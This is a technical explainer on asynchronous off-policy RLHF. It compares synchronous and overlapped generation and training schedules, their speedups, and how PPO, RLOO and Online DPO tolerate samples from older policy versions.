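# Asynchronous off-policy RLHF: generating samples and training on them at the same time

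## How RLHF works and why its stages wait for each other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model by alternating between generating answers with the model and updating it according to how good those answers were. Usually, each step waits for the other to finish. Asynchronous off-policy RLHF runs both at the same time on separate hardware, so the model learns from answers that a slightly older version of it produced. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed this schedule for RLHF in *Asynchronous RLHF* and measured its benefits and drawbacks.

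*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, usually on human-written demonstrations. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. This training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. The third step, reinforcement learning, is the one whose stages wait for each other. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the scores guide the language model's updates.

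### One step of the loop

The language model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In each step of the loop, the policy generates an answer, or sample, for every prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the samples. The trainer, the process that holds the weights, then updates them to make high-scoring samples more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The policy uses the new weights to generate samples in the next step.

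*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) gives an example from summarisation. A 22-year-old on Reddit describes falling for a friend while living with a girlfriend of five years. The starting model's summary mentions only the feelings for the friend, and the reward model scores it at −3.4. After RLHF, the model's summary also covers the long relationship and the distress, and it scores 2.9. The human-written summary scores −1.7, on a scale where human-written summaries average zero.

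The score is not the whole objective. The policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot|x)\big]$$

where x is the prompt, y a sample, r the reward model's score and π_init the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from that starting model: it is the average, over the policy's own samples, of the log of the sample's probability now divided by its probability at the start. The coefficient β sets the price of drift.

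Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for penalizing the policy's drift. The penalty encourages variety, so the policy does not collapse onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps samples close to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted. Noukhovitch and colleagues add that drift can make the model lose abilities.

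The worry about trust is well founded. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, it followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. This is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward.

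Huang and colleagues saw this in two of their one-billion-parameter runs, which drifted to a KL of about 50 and 85. Both runs did well on the objective above, even with the penalty included. But GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the runs' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the summaries were whole sentences run together without spaces.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy drifted but did not raise the gold score at a given amount of drift. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

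### On-policy, off-policy and lag

Training is on-policy when the samples in an update come from the current weights, and off-policy when they come from other weights, which here are older ones. A sample's lag is the number of updates the trainer has made since the version of the weights that generated it. The table compares three rounds of the two schedules and is adapted from a timeline for game-playing agents in *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

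| Round | Synchronous: the stages take turns | Asynchronous: the stages overlap | Lag when overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights 1 generate batch A; training on A gives weights 2 | Weights 1 generate batch A; the trainer has nothing to do yet | none |
| 2 | Weights 2 generate batch B; training on B gives weights 3 | Training on A gives weights 2, while weights 1 generate batch B | 0 |
| 3 | Weights 3 generate batch C; training on C gives weights 4 | Training on B gives weights 3, while weights 2 generate batch C | 1 |

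From the third round on, the overlapping schedule has a constant lag of one. In the third round, the trainer updates weights 2 using a batch generated by weights 1. In exchange for this lag, each round takes only as long as the slower of generation and training, while a synchronous round takes as long as both combined.

The mathematics behind the standard training methods assumes zero lag. Lambert points out that nobody quite achieves this in practice, because the generation software and the training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even with identical weights. Practitioners therefore already train on data that is only nearly on-policy, and what matters is how much further off-policy they can go.

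### Why the two jobs call for different software

A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. A 500-token answer therefore takes roughly 500 sequential passes through the network. Each pass does little arithmetic but reads a lot from memory, so most of the GPU's computing power goes unused unless it generates many answers at once. In training, the full answer already exists, so all its tokens go through the network together, in one forward pass and one backward pass. But training needs extra memory for the gradients, which show the direction to change each weight, and for the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight.

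Generation usually takes the larger share of the time. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training framework, put it at 80% for a seven-billion-parameter (7B) model. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured 65–72% of each step. The share rises as answers get longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

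Uneven answer lengths make this worse, because the whole batch has to wait for the last few long answers. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) analyses a workload in which a batch of 128 contains on average 2.8 extremely long answers, enough to delay the rest of the batch. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that one H100 GPU needs about three minutes to generate 512 answers of 2,000 tokens each with a 7B model, and 3.7 hours for 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each with a 32B model.

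Engineers have built separate programs for generation and training. Generation engines such as vLLM manage the memory that holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and they add new requests to the batch as soon as short answers finish. Training libraries split the weights and the optimiser's data across GPUs and speed up the backward pass. They can also generate text, but slowly. In 2024 Noukhovitch and colleagues compared vLLM with Hugging Face transformers, then the most popular training library, and found that vLLM was 12 times as fast at producing 128-token answers from a 7B model. The gap widened as models grew. Generating a batch of 1,024 answers to school mathematics problems took about 60 seconds with transformers on four A100 GPUs and about 11.5 seconds with vLLM on one. These figures reflect the software of 2024, but the gap arose because generation and training have different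 bottlenecks, and they still do.

### Two ways of taking turns

A synchronous system can arrange its GPUs in two ways. In the colocated layout, one set of GPUs switches between generation and training. Hugging Face notes that this layout needs fewer GPUs and that new weights reach the generation engine with almost no overhead because they are already on the same chip. No GPU is idle for a whole stage. The drawbacks are limited memory and the need to switch between jobs. According to *OpenRLHF*, frameworks that keep every model on the same GPUs leave too little memory for the large batches that make generation efficient.

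Noukhovitch and colleagues describe NeMo-Aligner, NVIDIA's synchronous library, which they regard as arguably the best of its kind in 2024. It converts the model on the fly from the training format to the format of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's generation engine. The engine takes so long to build that it has to stay in GPU memory throughout, so the trainer must save memory by recomputing intermediate results, which slows it down. The library is also hard to maintain. Its maintainers spent a month and a half integrating version 0.13 of the engine, and version 0.14 came out the same week. These problems don't show that colocation is slower, and the researchers concede that well-optimised synchronous libraries probably outperform their own setup.

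The separate layout, which Hugging Face calls disaggregated, gives generation and training their own sets of GPUs. Each job can then run on the software that suits it, and the new weights travel over a network link after each update. If the schedule stays synchronous, one set of GPUs is always idle. For example, if generation takes 20 seconds and training takes 30, the generation GPUs are idle 60% of the time and the training GPUs 40%. An asynchronous schedule can recover this idle time by overlapping the two jobs, which only this layout allows.

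### Where the remedy came from

Researchers who train agents to play video games met the same problem years earlier. Their agents learn by playing, and the game simulators, which mostly run on ordinary processors, left the GPUs idle. A3C, a method from 2016, ran many copies of the game in parallel threads, each of which computed its own updates without waiting for the rest. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, fully separated playing from training. "Actors" play and send records of their games to a "learner", which alone updates the weights. Their system processed 250,000 frames per second, over 30 times the rate of A3C on a single machine. Part of that gain came from more hardware, since A3C spread over 200 processors reached 46,000 to 50,000 frames per second. They called the drawback "policy-lag", meaning that the learner may be several updates ahead of the actor whose games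 it is training on. To compensate, they reweighted the data by how likely the current policy was to make the same moves. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2, described in 2019, also separated the two roles, and its developers found that stale data slowed learning.

In IMPALA, the lag depends on how fast the machines are. *Cleanba* tested an implementation of IMPALA in which actors received new weights 12 or 13 times during a single 240-step stretch of play. Slowing the learner by one second per update cut that to about once and noticeably changed the learning curves, even though every setting was the same. Cleanba keeps the lag at exactly one by passing data between actor and learner through queues that hold one item, so neither can run ahead. Noukhovitch and colleagues, including Cleanba's first author, Shengyi Huang, adopted this design for language models.

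Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the wait for generation altogether by training the policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons, with no reward model and no sampling during training. It needs much less compute, but Noukhovitch and colleagues cite several comparisons from 2024 in which such offline training scored worse than online methods. The explanation they adopt is that the model never gets feedback on its own answers. Asynchronous RLHF is a compromise that trains the model on its own answers, but uses ones generated by an earlier version of it.

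### The test setting: summarising Reddit posts

Most of the experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues use TL;DR, a benchmark that Stiennon and colleagues made from 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. Short texts make the experiments quick, but they are also an easy case, since no answer comes near the lengths at which generation takes nine tenths of the time.

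The policies are openly available Pythia language models with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. In the standard run, the trainer makes 256 updates on 512 samples each, about 131,000 samples in all. Following Gao and colleagues, the researchers relabel the human comparisons with a "gold" reward model, which they list at 6.7 billion parameters, and treat its judgments as the truth. They then train a smaller reward model on the relabelled data and train the policy against only that smaller model. If the policy starts to exploit the smaller model's mistakes, the gold model's scores show it.

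The first of two measures for each result is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the gold model scores the policy's summary above the human-written one. Before any reinforcement learning, the win rate is 25% for the 410M model, 27% for the 1B model and 35% for the 2.8B model.

The other measure is KL drift, which the researchers estimate by perplexity, based on how unlikely the policy's summaries are under the starting model. A perplexity of 1 means the starting model would have predicted every token with certainty, and the three models begin at about 1.07. Perplexity is a rough substitute for the KL divergence because it leaves out how varied the policy's own answers are. A policy that kept repeating a few phrases to which the starting model already gave high probability would appear close to that model by this measure, even after a real change.

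The two numbers should be considered together, since a policy can often reach a higher win rate by drifting more. One training method is better than another if it gives a higher win rate at the same drift, or less drift at the same win rate.

The gold model comes from the work of Huang and colleagues, whose largest reward model (6.9 billion parameters by their count) agreed with the human labels in about 69% of validation pairs. For comparison, Stiennon and colleagues found in the original project that researchers agreed with one another about summaries 73% of the time. The gold model is reasonable for comparing training schedules on the same task, but a 60% win rate under it does not mean that 60% of human readers would prefer the trained model's summary.

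## Running generation and training at the same time

Noukhovitch and colleagues first generate one batch of samples from the initial model, with no training running. In each later step, the trainer scores the previous batch with the reward model and makes one update, while the generator answers a new set of prompts using a copy of the weights from the start of the step. When both have finished, the trainer gets the new samples and the generator gets the new weights for the next step.

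This handover produces the constant lag of one update shown in the earlier timeline. The generator answers each new set of prompts while the trainer is still making an update, so every batch after the first is one update old when the trainer uses it. The lag can't grow, even if one job is much faster than the other, because the trainer makes exactly one update per batch and the faster job waits for the slower one.

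The reward model and the KL penalty do not change, and the schedule works with any of the usual training objectives. Most of the runs use Online DPO, which samples two answers to each prompt, ranks them by reward and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In tests, it was the objective most robust to old samples.

### What a step costs

With scoring and overhead counted, the step times under the two schedules are

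$$T_{\text{sync}} = T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{score}} + T_{\text{train}} + o_{\text{sync}}$$

$$T_{\text{async}} = \max(T_{\text{gen}},\; T_{\text{score}} + T_{\text{train}}) + o_{\text{async}}$$

The o terms are overhead. The speed ratio is the synchronous time divided by the asynchronous time. Without overhead, it is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if generation and training take equally long.

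The researchers' run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, comes close to that balance. They trained Rho 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on four L40S GPUs, one for generation and three for training. An answer gets a reward of 1 if its final result matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, so scoring takes almost no time. Per step, generation took 12.2 seconds, scoring 0.1 and training 12.8. These add up to 25.1 seconds, and the synchronous step took 25.5. Perfect overlap would have cut it to 12.9 seconds, but overhead added 2.2. The asynchronous step therefore took 15.1 seconds, making it 1.69 times as fast as the synchronous step instead of nearly twice as fast.

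Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest two causes for the overhead. One is Python's global interpreter lock, which lets only one thread run Python code at a time. Their program uses one thread for generation and one for training. The heavy numerical work can run in parallel, but the Python code around it cannot, so the threads delay each other. The other cause is communication. Passing samples to the trainer takes little time, but sending the new weights to the generator can be slow, and training has to pause for it.

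Overlapping the jobs also added overhead in their largest experiment, a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B. When the jobs ran one after the other, generation took 21 seconds per step and training took 33. When they overlapped, they took 26 and 39 seconds. The step time therefore fell from 54 seconds to 39, rather than to the 33 it would have been without overhead. The researchers note that sending weights less often would reduce the overhead, but the samples would then be older.

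How long the transfer takes varies a great deal between systems. The 2025 *Recipe* for one-step asynchronous training from verl, an open-source training framework, describes the time as negligible, at under 300 milliseconds in most cases. verl's *Delta Weight Sync* (2026) reports 9.1 seconds per step for a full transfer at 7B and 36.9 seconds at 72B. Only 1–3% of the bytes change in a typical step, and sending just those cut the times to 3.8 and 12.0 seconds.

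### The end-to-end runs

For the chatbot experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 human-written demonstrations. They sampled three more answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o judge every pair among the four answers, and trained a reward model on its judgments. They then ran reinforcement learning for 100,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens each. They ran the experiment with Online DPO and again with PPO, an older objective that raises the probability of answers that score better than a learned estimate. To measure the chatbot's win rates, GPT-4o compared its answers with human-written ones on held-out prompts.

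| Run | Hardware | Quality, synchronous / asynchronous | Minutes, synchronous / asynchronous | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries, Pythia 2.8B, Online DPO | 4 A100 | Win rate and drift match | "25% faster" | 1.25 or 1.33 |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, Online DPO | 8 H100 | 57.2% / 57.2% win rate | 230 / 142 in the main text; 213 / 154 in the appendix | 1.62; 1.38 |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, PPO | 8 H100 | 53.0% / 52.6% win rate | 507 / 446 | 1.14 |
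| GSM8K, Rho 1B, Online DPO | 4 L40S | 52.2% / 52.6% of problems solved | 218 / 129 | 1.69 |

Asynchronous training sped up the chatbot and GSM8K runs by almost the same factor, 1.62 and 1.69. The paper describes them as 38% and 68% faster, but the two percentages have different bases. The chatbot run went from 230 minutes to 142, which is 38% less time. The GSM8K run went from 218 minutes to 129, which is a 69% increase in speed. The 25% reported for summaries could be either kind of percentage, so the table gives two values.

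The chatbot's reported speedup of 1.62 is probably too high. The appendix lists 213 and 154 minutes for the same comparison, a ratio of 1.38, and the step times of 54 and 39 seconds give the same ratio. Perfect overlap would have given 1.64, so 1.62 is close to an ideal that the researchers say they missed. If 1.38 is correct, the mathematics task gained more than the chatbot, mostly because its generation and training times were more closely matched.

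Asynchronous training sped up PPO much less than Online DPO. The caption to PPO's training curves gives the same 38% speedup as for Online DPO, but the run took 507 minutes synchronously and 446 asynchronously, a ratio of only 1.14. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well an answer will score, which takes memory and time. Training then takes up most of the run, so overlapping it with generation saves little. If generation took as long as it did with Online DPO, it would account for roughly 80 of the 507 minutes, and even perfect overlap could not have raised the ratio above about 1.2.

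The runs produced models of similar quality. The 0.4-point difference on GSM8K amounts to about five of the 1,319 test problems, well within chance. Drift was also nearly identical, with perplexities of 1.0916 and 1.0922. The two Online DPO chatbots' answers averaged 286 and 291 tokens, so any bias GPT-4o has toward long answers is unlikely to be masking a difference in quality. All of these results are for a lag of one.

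### Using the spare time

When generation and training take different amounts of time, one set of GPUs still sits idle for part of each step. Moving GPUs from one job to the other helps, but there are only a few ways to split a four-GPU machine. In the 2.8B summarisation run, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generating on one, so the generation GPU was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried to use such idle time.

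If generation is slower than training, the trainer can update more than once on each batch. In tests of one, two and three updates per batch, extra updates gave a higher win rate for the same number of samples at 410M and 1B. At every model size, they also caused more drift at a given win rate. Some of this drift may come from greater lag, because repeated updates also make the samples older. With three updates per batch, the trainer starts each batch already three updates ahead of the model that generated it, and is five ahead when it starts the last update.

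If training is slower than generation, the generator can produce four answers per prompt instead of two, and the trainer can use only the best and the worst. Generation and scoring then take twice as long, while training takes the same time. In the summarisation task, this roughly doubled the reward gap within each pair. Learning sped up so much that the researchers halved both the learning rate and the number of steps and still reached the same win rate. At 2.8B, this was 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous run. (The paper's introduction gives "250% faster", which would literally mean 3.5 times as fast.) The change again increased drift. The increase was smaller in larger models but still visible at 2.8B.

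Not all of that 2.5 comes from overlapping generation and training. A synchronous system could also sample four answers and halve its steps, although it would have to wait for the extra generation. In the GSM8K experiment, both systems sampled four answers and kept two, so its ratio of 1.69 is a better guide to the effect of overlap alone.

### How strong was the synchronous baseline?

The summarisation comparison changes both the schedule and the generation software, so it can't show how much the schedule alone contributed. The synchronous runs generated text with Hugging Face transformers on all four GPUs, while the asynchronous runs used the much faster vLLM on one. The researchers credit vLLM for the way the advantage grew with model size.

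The chatbot and GSM8K runs are cleaner comparisons because both arms use vLLM and divide the GPUs the same way. But this division leaves GPUs idle in the synchronous arm. In the chatbot run, one GPU sat idle for 33 of every 54 seconds and the other seven for 21, which wasted about 42% of the available GPU time. OpenRLHF did work this way in 2024, but colocated systems, which have no such gaps, were also an option. If the same work had been spread perfectly over all eight GPUs, a step would have taken 31.5 seconds, less than the 39 that the asynchronous system needed. The objection is therefore serious, and the researchers' concession about well-optimised synchronous libraries supports it.

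Generation doesn't spread perfectly, however, and this is where the schedule can still win. A long answer takes just as many sequential passes on sixteen GPUs as on four. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a description of Alibaba's ROLL Flash system, put this into a formula. Suppose K GPUs process N samples, with average generation and training times μ_gen and μ_train per sample, and the longest answer takes L. If the trainer uses each sample once, their upper bounds on the time per step are

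$$T_{\text{sync}} \le \frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}}+\mu_{\text{train}}) + L$$

$$T_{\text{async}} \le \frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}}+\mu_{\text{train}}) + \frac{L}{\alpha+1}$$

where α is the largest lag allowed and the asynchronous system divides its GPUs between the jobs in the best proportion. The first term is the same in both. Dividing the GPUs saves no work at all, and the whole difference lies in waiting for the longest answer. ROLL Flash generates continuously, so the second bound is too generous to the 2024 method, whose generator finishes each batch before starting another. On the same number of GPUs, Lu and colleagues measured speed ratios of up to 2.24 over synchronous training on tasks with checkable answers.

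In a more direct test, verl's developers compared a one-step overlap with colocated training on the same hardware. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve math problems. The overlapped version used four GPUs for generation and twelve for training. KAMiPan (2025), a contributor to the project, later repeated the test with another generation engine, SGLang.

| Generation and training software | Answer limit (tokens) | Seconds per step, colocated / overlapped | Step ratio | Total time, colocated / overlapped | Total ratio |
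|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM and FSDP2 | 20,480 | 749 / 520 | 1.44 | 19h 18m / 15h 34m | 1.24 |
| vLLM and Megatron | 8,192 | 699 / 566 | 1.23 | 18h 21m / 13h 06m | 1.40 |
| SGLang and FSDP2 | 8,192 | 452 / 406 | 1.11 | 12h 25m / 11h 12m | 1.11 |

The times in the first two rows are inconsistent. Dividing total time by step time gives 93 colocated steps and 108 overlapped steps in the first row, but 95 and 83 in the second. Perhaps the two overlapped totals are swapped, since switching them would put all four counts between 91 and 99. Either way, the combined totals for the two rows give a ratio of 1.31.

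Overlapping generation and training is faster than a colocated baseline, but by less than the 2024 comparisons suggest. The step times show why. With vLLM and FSDP2, generation time less than doubled, from 247 seconds to 458, when generation went from sixteen GPUs to four, because much of that time is spent on a few long answers. In the SGLang test, generation took only 131 of the 452 seconds, so overlap could save little time, and training slowed from 199 seconds to 245 with fewer GPUs. Accuracy under majority voting rose by about eight points in the first test, fell by two in the second and barely changed in the third, so these tests don't show a consistent loss at a lag of one.

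verl has since moved on. verl's *Recipe* for a fully asynchronous trainer (2026) notes that a one-step overlap cannot completely remove the wait for long answers. By November 2026, according to verl's *One-step-off training*, the developers had moved the one-step version to a separate repository tied to an older release.

### Overlap without old samples

Generation and training can also overlap with no lag. In *Periodic Asynchrony*, Lu and Luo (2025) overlap them within a single step. Their system sends the current weights to the generator before each batch. As answers arrive, the trainer computes their gradients and adds them to a running total while the generator produces the rest. The trainer updates the weights only after processing the whole batch, so every answer comes from the current weights. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, the update is the same as in synchronous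 training.

Ideally, the step again takes as long as the slower of generation and training, so the speedup is still at most 2. In practice it takes longer, because the trainer has to wait for the first answers and the generator has to wait for the update at the end. The method also depends on answers finishing at different times, since if they all arrived at the end, the trainer would have nothing to do until then.

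On Huawei's Ascend processors, Lu and Luo measured a ratio of 1.92 with an 8B model and 2.0 with a 7B model on GSM8K. A 32B model gained less, with a ratio of 1.28 at a 16,000-token limit and 1.66 at an 8,000-token limit. Their synchronous runs kept generation and training on separate processors, so the objection to the 2024 figures applies here too. Compared with verl's colocated training, the ratio was 1.24 for the 8B model and 1.61 for the 32B model, although the two frameworks differ in more than their schedules. verl's developers tried a similar approach on 128 GPUs, passing samples to the trainer as they finished but carrying none over when the generator's weights were updated. They reported a ratio of about 1.6 over colocated training, and 2.35 once they allowed older samples and interrupted answers.

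So a good part of the speed-up does not require old samples. The rest is worth having only if the lag does not lower quality too much, and Lu and Luo offer one piece of evidence against the 2024 results. They trained a 1.5B model on GSM8K with AReaL, an asynchronous framework, with its staleness limit set to one. The model solved 68.1% of the test problems, compared with 77.6% when trained with their own system and 78.2% with verl. They name old samples as a possible cause. The gap of more than nine points is too large to be explained by chance in which test problems were chosen, but AReaL also uses different software and a modified objective, and Lu and Luo did not vary the lag on its own.

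## Which training objectives tolerate old samples

Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the lag on its own in an experiment where generation and training still take turns. The policy generates N batches of samples in one go, and the trainer then makes one update on each. The first update uses fresh samples, and the last uses samples generated N − 1 updates earlier, so the lag runs from 0 to N − 1. With N = 64, the policy generates only four times in the standard run of 256 updates. The asynchronous schedule has a constant lag of one, which equals the average lag when N = 3.

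The first experiment trained PPO on the summarisation task, with N from 1 to 64. N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar win rates, which then fell as N grew. On a plot of win rate against KL drift, however, all the runs lay on roughly the same curve. Older samples slowed PPO's progress along the curve but did not increase the drift at a given win rate. A slower run might catch up with more updates, but every run had 256, so the experiment can't show whether it would. The extra updates would also use up some of the time saved by overlapping generation and training.

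### Where the old policy enters each objective

An older policy generates samples with different frequencies than the current policy would. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO correct for this with the importance ratio, which is a sample's probability under the current policy π divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, π_old.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one good and one bad. The old policy gave them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the current policy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A hundred old samples contain about 20 good answers and 80 bad ones. The importance ratios are 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for the good answer and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for the bad one. Weighting the samples by these ratios gives about 30 good and 70 bad, the same counts we would expect from the current policy.

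PPO applies the ratio to each token and limits its effect by clipping. It maximises the sum over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}$$

where the advantage A_t measures how much better the outcome was than PPO's learned estimate. Take a ratio of 1.5, an advantage of +2 and ε = 0.2. The unclipped term is 3 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO takes the smaller, 2.4, which no longer depends on the current weights, so this token has no further effect on the update. The policy has already raised its probability enough. If the advantage is −2, the terms are −3 and −2.4, and PPO takes −3. The update can then still lower the probability of a bad token that has become more likely.

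Ratios for whole answers are harder to handle because they are products of the token ratios. If each token of a 128-token answer becomes 2% more likely, the answer's ratio is about 12.6, and a few such answers can dominate a batch.

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) does without PPO's learned estimate. It samples several answers to each prompt and judges each one against the average reward of the others. With two answers, it maximises

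$$\tfrac12\big[(R_1-R_2)\log\pi(y_1|x)+(R_2-R_1)\log\pi(y_2|x)\big]$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the answers' rewards. (The paper's appendix prints a minus sign between the two terms. That must be a slip, since both answers would then move in the same direction.) The old policy doesn't appear in this formula.

It doesn't appear in Online DPO's objective either:

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

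Here y₊ is the answer with the higher reward, y₋ is the answer with the lower reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The ratios compare the current policy with the fixed starting model. The old policy only determines which pairs of answers are in the training data.

### Does RLOO need a correction?

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, argue that RLOO is already sound on old samples. Their method, CoPG, subtracts a penalty for drift from each answer's reward,

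$$R^{\pi}(y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y|x)}$$

and then follows the gradient

$$\big(R^{\pi}(y_1)-R^{\pi}(y_2)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2|x)\big)$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is RLOO's gradient for two answers. CoPG's objective provably has the same unique optimum whatever policy generated the samples, as long as that policy can produce the same set of answers as the starting model. This optimum is the optimal policy of standard RLHF, π*(y|x) ∝ π_init(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Under that policy, all answers have the same penalised reward, so the first bracket is zero for every pair, whichever policy generated it.

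In a toy problem with three options worth 2.5, 2 and 1, CoPG found the optimal policy from data in which the best option made up at most 10% of the samples. Ordinary policy gradient made the policy worse without a baseline, and settled on the wrong policy with the usual baseline, the policy's expected reward.

Noukhovitch and colleagues disagree. They write CoPG's objective for one sample as log(π/π_old) × A, where A is the difference in reward between the two answers. Since log(π/π_old) = log π − log π_old and the second term is constant, it vanishes from the gradient. What remains is plain RLOO, and they don't see how an update with no reference to the old policy can correct for it. Their alternative, Proximal RLOO, drops the logarithm and maximises (π/π_old) × A. The ratio then survives in the gradient,

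$$\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1|x)}\;A\;\nabla\log\pi(y_1|x)$$

and they clip it as PPO does. In the N-batch experiment, CoPG's performance fell to zero by N = 16, while Proximal RLOO held up.

The collapse is compatible with the theorem, which identifies the optimum but doesn't guarantee that 256 noisy updates will reach it safely. The theorem also depends on recomputing the penalty with the current weights at every update, since the penalty brings the difference between two answers to zero. Noukhovitch and colleagues write the formula with a fixed reward difference, so nothing in it stops the policy once it has moved far enough. If their code also kept the penalty fixed, they did not test CoPG as its inventors define it.

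Their comparison also changes both the ratio and the clipping. Yao and Chen (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive a close relative of RLOO without assuming anything about where the samples came from. They name two principles for making such methods work off-policy: regularising the policy updates and actively shaping the training data. On that view, clipping may have made Proximal RLOO work by limiting its updates, and the ratio may have mattered less. A run with the ratio but no clipping would help settle this.

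### Online DPO held up best

Noukhovitch and colleagues then compared PPO, Proximal RLOO and Online DPO at N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. PPO was best on fresh samples but got much worse as N grew. Proximal RLOO did too, even with its off-policy correction. Online DPO kept most of its performance. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate than the others with less drift, and it was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. PPO may still be usable at short lags, since the asynchronous 8B PPO run matched the synchronous one at a lag of one.

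The researchers conclude that Online DPO's greater tolerance may come from the contrast between a better and a worse answer, rather than from the extra information in having two answers per prompt. They tested this with Best-of-2, which also samples two answers but fine-tunes the policy on the better one and discards the other. Best-of-2 lost performance as N grew.

That is a reasonable guess, but Best-of-2 differs in other ways too, including a learning rate a third as high, chosen because the method overfits quickly. RLOO is a bigger problem for the explanation. The paper's main text describes it as sampling one answer per prompt, but the appendix gives two. With two answers, its gradient contrasts them as Online DPO's does, so contrast alone can't be the full explanation.

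RLOO and online DPO may differ in how well they tolerate old samples because they scale their updates differently. RLOO's update is proportional to the reward difference. Online DPO's update shrinks as the current policy favors the preferred answer more strongly than the starting model did, so an old pair has little further effect once the policy has learned that preference. This follows from the formulas, but the experiments do not test whether it explains the result.

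Larger policies also tolerated old samples better. The researchers trained 410M, 1B and 2.8B policies with Online DPO at N = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, keeping the reward model at 410M. The 410M policy's results varied widely, with N = 16 and N = 32 far from its best. At 2.8B, even the worst run, N = 64, came close to the best. Larger reward models did not improve tolerance in the same way. They let a 410M policy reach a given win rate with less drift, as Gao and colleagues had found, but win rates still fell with lag, and at N = 64 the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate. The trend for policies is based on three sizes and one task with short answers, so it is encouraging but weak evidence about larger models.

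### An 8B test of Online DPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at Meta with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They copied the trainer's weights to the generator every s updates, so s corresponds to N and the lag runs from 0 to s − 1. For maths, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. For instruction following, they used an 8B reward model to pick the best and worst answers to real users' requests. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of maths problems, and results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which another model judges the answers.

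| Training method | Math500 | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO, generator never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | not run | not run | not run |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | not run | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
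| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In maths, refreshing the generator every hundred updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. Scores for the three refresh intervals differed by about the size of the standard errors, which are a little over one point. Never refreshing the generator lowered the score by about five points. On AlpacaEval, never refreshing lowered the score by 30 points, while refreshing every ten updates scored within two points of refreshing after every update.

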